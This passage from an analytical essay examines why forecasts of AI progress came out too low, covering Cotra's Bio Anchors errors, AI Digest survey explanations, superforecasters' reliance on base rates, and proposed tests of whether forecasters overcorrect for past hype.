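Her forecasts for 2025 had been too high on most benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. In Planned Obsolescence she called this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical use. A general tendency to underestimate AI would have made both kinds of forecast too low.

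She also struggled to work out why her revenue forecast was wrong. At first she thought she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which came to about the $17 billion she had forecast. Then she realised she must have multiplied the survey's outdated starting figure by a growth factor. Applying that factor to the correct figure would have given about $24 billion, roughly halving her error. If a careful forecaster can be unsure why she chose a number a year earlier, other people's brief explanations deserve some caution.

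In August 2026 Cotra scored the ten tasks she had set for the year. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she judged mathematics to be well ahead of her forecasts, playing and designing games a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. A uniform discount should have left her too cautious about all five, so it is hard to reconcile with these results. She underestimated progress most in mathematics, where software can check the answers. By then, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers confirmed. She pointed out that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

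Around the time she made the forecasts, several people whose views she respects had told her that her forecasts were probably too bullish. Any pressure she felt from colleagues was therefore towards caution, though she doesn't say that it changed her numbers.

### The Bio Anchors model

Cotra's best-known forecast went wrong in a similar way, although it was based on far more calculation. In 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy, she published a report on "biological anchors" (usually called Bio Anchors). It estimated when someone could afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

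She first estimated how much computation the training would require if developers used the methods of 2020. Since nobody knew, she took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. One started from the computing power of a human brain, and another from all the computation that animal brains had performed during evolution. She then forecast how much computation developers would have, based on how much they would spend, how much computation a dollar would buy and how efficiently their algorithms would use it. Halving the computation an algorithm needs for the same result has the same effect as doubling the supply, so she combined all three factors into "effective" computation.

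Dividing the required computation by what developers had in 2020 gives the factor by which the supply had to grow, and the growth rate then determines how long that would take.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (XPT is the 2022 tournament) reports that the model gave a 46% chance that enough computation would be affordable by 2050. Cotra's overall median for transformative AI was 2050, and she moved it to 2040 in August 2022.

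Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten describes the required computation as about a trillion times what was available. Closing that gap takes 22 years at the rate Cotra expected and 12 at the actual rate. Cotra's actual dates were later than this simple calculation implies, partly because she expected the growth in spending to slow.

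Her forecasts for spending and the price of computation were close. Her largest error was in the efficiency of algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she forecast. That error accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth she failed to predict, counted in doublings. She also did not account for companies spending longer training each model.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow test with a clear target than on general AI.

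She did apply a discount that made her forecast less accurate, but it wasn't a response to past hype. Removing it would have closed less than a third of the gap between 30% and 200%. Most of the error came from the data, which measured progress at matching AlexNet. That had become an easy task, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model's results were overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. With Cotra's best guesses, the model gave only an 8% chance that enough computation would be affordable by 2030. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030 for general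 AI.

The review shows only that the forecast's growth rates were too low. It doesn't prove that 2050 was too late, because transformative AI hasn't arrived and the biological guesses could still be far too low.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance. The commenter argued that if she had used a higher figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter also pointed out that she attributed her move to 2040 mostly to further thought and conversation, and that opinion around her had moved in the same direction.

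Someone replied that Cotra had little freedom, because the image-recognition study was the only one of its kind. Cotra does mention an earlier study by Katja Grace in her report, but a colleague had told her that it suggested similar or slightly slower progress. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 revision had changed about five other parts of the model, all toward earlier dates, so reasonable choices in 2020 could have produced an earlier date too. This shows only that social pressure could have influenced the result. The revision also came before the largest shift in opinion, which followed the release of ChatGPT.

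### Reasons given in the AI Digest survey

Only a few dozen of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey explained their forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI read the explanations to find out why the median forecast for Cybench, the cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. Some people had said that the test looked hard and hadn't extended the existing trend. Others expected AI companies not to report high scores, because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks, which would bring more scrutiny.

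The second reason is about companies' behaviour, and it can lead to a low forecast of a published score even if the forecaster doesn't underestimate AI. Someone who privately expected models to reach 82% could have entered 60% because she wrongly thought the best result would stay secret.

Outdated data affected other answers. Some people forecasting SWE-bench Verified scores started from 55%, although OpenAI's o3 had already reached about 72%. The organisers had taken several weeks to update the survey page. Many of those who explained their revenue forecasts assumed that revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year. Their arithmetic was correct, but that growth rate no longer held.

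Some forecasts could also be too low because forecasters misunderstood what a test required. Models could do much of OSWorld, the test of computer use, through text commands, without looking at the screen. Forecasters who were cautious about OSWorld often thought it depended on understanding images, which language models did badly.

Epoch AI doesn't list AI's history of failed predictions among the reasons survey participants gave. But this survey was unlikely to show overcorrection for those failures, because most participants were newcomers to the field who expected fast progress.

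### Superforecasters, base rates and old figures

Superforecasters usually start from base rates, and the 2022 tournament shows how this can go wrong when a quantity is growing fast. Participants forecast the cost of the most expensive AI training run. Many took the current cost and applied "a modest multiplier", as Hadshar puts it in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Hadshar cites an Epoch AI estimate that someone had already spent $60 million on a run by 2023.

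The superforecasters' median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 implied that spending would grow by about 9% a year, doubling every 8.4 years and increasing about 8.5-fold over the whole period. A model by Epoch AI assumed growth of 34% to 91% a year. Even at the lower rate, spending would grow 8.5-fold in about seven years. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Bio Anchors, the chance that enough computation would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, mainly because spending grew slowly. The result implies a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI.

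Some participants also used old prices for computer chips, so they unknowingly forecast that computation would cost more in the future than it already did. This is the clearest example of outdated data in the tournament, and the error can be explained without considering forecasters' attitudes to AI.

The spending forecasts are harder to interpret. A person who applies a modest multiplier may expect spending to level off, or may never have calculated how much spending would grow at a steady rate over 26 years. Participants gave amounts, not growth rates, so their forecasts don't show which applies.

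Superforecaster Dan Mayland compounded growth correctly when he forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he started from the share at the end of 2024, 0.27%, and assumed that it would double every year. That gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, the figures he entered. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland attributed the difference to the regulations and physical obstacles that companies face in each new city, so if his forecast proves too low, the reason won't be that he miscalculated exponential growth.

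Mayland put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 at 40%, about twice the median forecast of either experts or superforecasters. He gave a lot of weight to Demis Hassabis's statement that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one. The historical record suggests slow progress, since the seven problems are about a century old on average and mathematicians have solved only one.

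He gave only 2% for 2027, because the institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. Even if OpenAI's claimed proof of September 2026 is correct, it can't count before the autumn of 2028. A low forecast like this reflects the rules of the question and is weak evidence of how fast the forecaster thinks AI is improving.

Mayland also considered how he might be wrong. He said he might be believing too much AI hype, but thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress. He may not be typical, since the Forecasting Research Institute chose him for the interview and he works on its expert panel.

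Reliance on base rates would also explain why superforecasters expected less change than experts in both AI and climate technology, whereas a particular distrust of AI would affect only their AI forecasts. But a habit of expecting little change doesn't explain why both groups overestimated progress in climate technology.

### Direct evidence of overcorrection

Some forecasters cited past hype. Participants in the 2022 tournament worked in teams, and each team summarised its members' arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute published extracts from the summaries about the risk of human extinction from AI. One team wrote that AI "has missed forecast attainment points before", another mentioned "previous bold claims" by Ray Kurzweil and others that hadn't come true, and a third said that AI experts and enthusiasts had erred towards "extreme optimism". Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell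 us about AI timelines?* lists the same argument among the reasons teams gave for later dates.

This is the reasoning that the overcorrection theory predicts. But other participants drew the opposite lesson from the record. One team noted that progress in particular areas of AI was often faster than experts predicted, and another participant argued that researchers ten years earlier would have thought the latest systems very unlikely by 2022. The summaries don't show how much any of these arguments changed the forecasts.

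The appeals to past hype were about distant events, so nobody can score those forecasts yet. Superforecasters gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI", a system that passes a demanding set of tests, would exist by 2060. The nine AI experts who answered gave the same chance by 2046. Forecasts of near-term test scores did prove too low, but there is no comparable evidence that participants were thinking about past failures when they made them.

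The wording of the long-range questions may have made forecasters more sceptical. Superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists. But in a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that it would exist by 2070, even though the later deadline should have made the chance higher. Perhaps people discount the idea more when asked about it directly. However, the survey also used a strict definition, which required cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly, and more superforecasters answered it than answered the Bostrom question.

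Comparing superforecasters with AI experts tests more directly whether forecasters become too cautious because their own predictions about AI failed. If they do, experts should underestimate progress more than superforecasters, most of whom have no career in AI. Instead, superforecasters underestimated it more. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that, on average, they gave the tournament's four AI outcomes less than half the probability that experts did.

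This is good evidence that forecasters can be too cautious without having been personally disappointed. They could still have overcorrected because of what they learned from other people, since the team summaries show that some participants knew about earlier failures. Superforecasters study many subjects and may have read more about failed predictions than a young AI researcher has.

The general public is less likely to know that history, and it expected slower progress than experts did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the public's forecasts with those of 339 experts. The median member of the public expected AI to score 50% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median expert expected 75%. The public also expected AI to assist with 10% of American working hours by then, compared with the experts' 18%.

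Lack of current information would explain this better than overcorrection. But if closeness to the technology were all that mattered, computer scientists should have expected faster progress than economists and policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these groups, few of them statistically significant. The experts may all have known enough about current AI that working more closely with it made little difference to their forecasts.

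The panel also thought continued rapid progress was less likely than AI company leaders do. On average, the experts gave a 28% chance that AI in 2030 would be close to its 2025 level, and a 23% chance of the rapid scenario that best matched those leaders' claims. Someone could expect such a slowdown because of past hype or because of limits on money, electricity or data.

### Tests that could separate the causes

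Outdated starting values and growth rates best explain the near-term errors. Cotra's time-horizon forecast, the revenue forecasts and the tournament's chip prices all contain such errors. Base rates help explain why superforecasters gave lower forecasts than experts. The evidence for overcorrection comes mostly from long-range forecasts, and there is hardly any direct evidence that careful forecasters miscalculated compound growth. However, this comparison relies on the few forecasters who explained their reasoning, and forecasters may find it easier to admit to using old data than to being prejudiced.

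Comparing forecasters by age and experience would better test whether personal experience of failure makes people too cautious. If it does, researchers who lived through the disappointments of the 1980s should give later dates than equally well-informed newcomers and underestimate near-term progress more. Epoch AI's analysis doesn't compare accuracy by experience, and few of the survey's participants were veterans. Even a clear difference could have other causes, because older researchers may also work on different problems or follow new models less closely.

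Researchers could avoid that difficulty with an experiment that randomly assigns forecasters to three groups. Before answering, one group would read about failed AI predictions, another would see the latest scores and growth rates, and the third would get only the question. If reading about the failures made forecasts lower and less accurate, this would be direct evidence of overcorrection. If seeing the latest figures removed most of the error, outdated data would be the better explanation. Asking everyone for a growth rate as well as a final value would reveal mistakes in arithmetic.

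Murphy and colleagues have collected 1.7 million words of reasoning from their panel. As the panel's questions resolve, researchers could check whether forecasters who cite past hype underestimate AI progress more than those who don't. This would test the link on far more forecasts than the few explanations available so far allow, though it wouldn't prove that the memory of past hype caused the errors.
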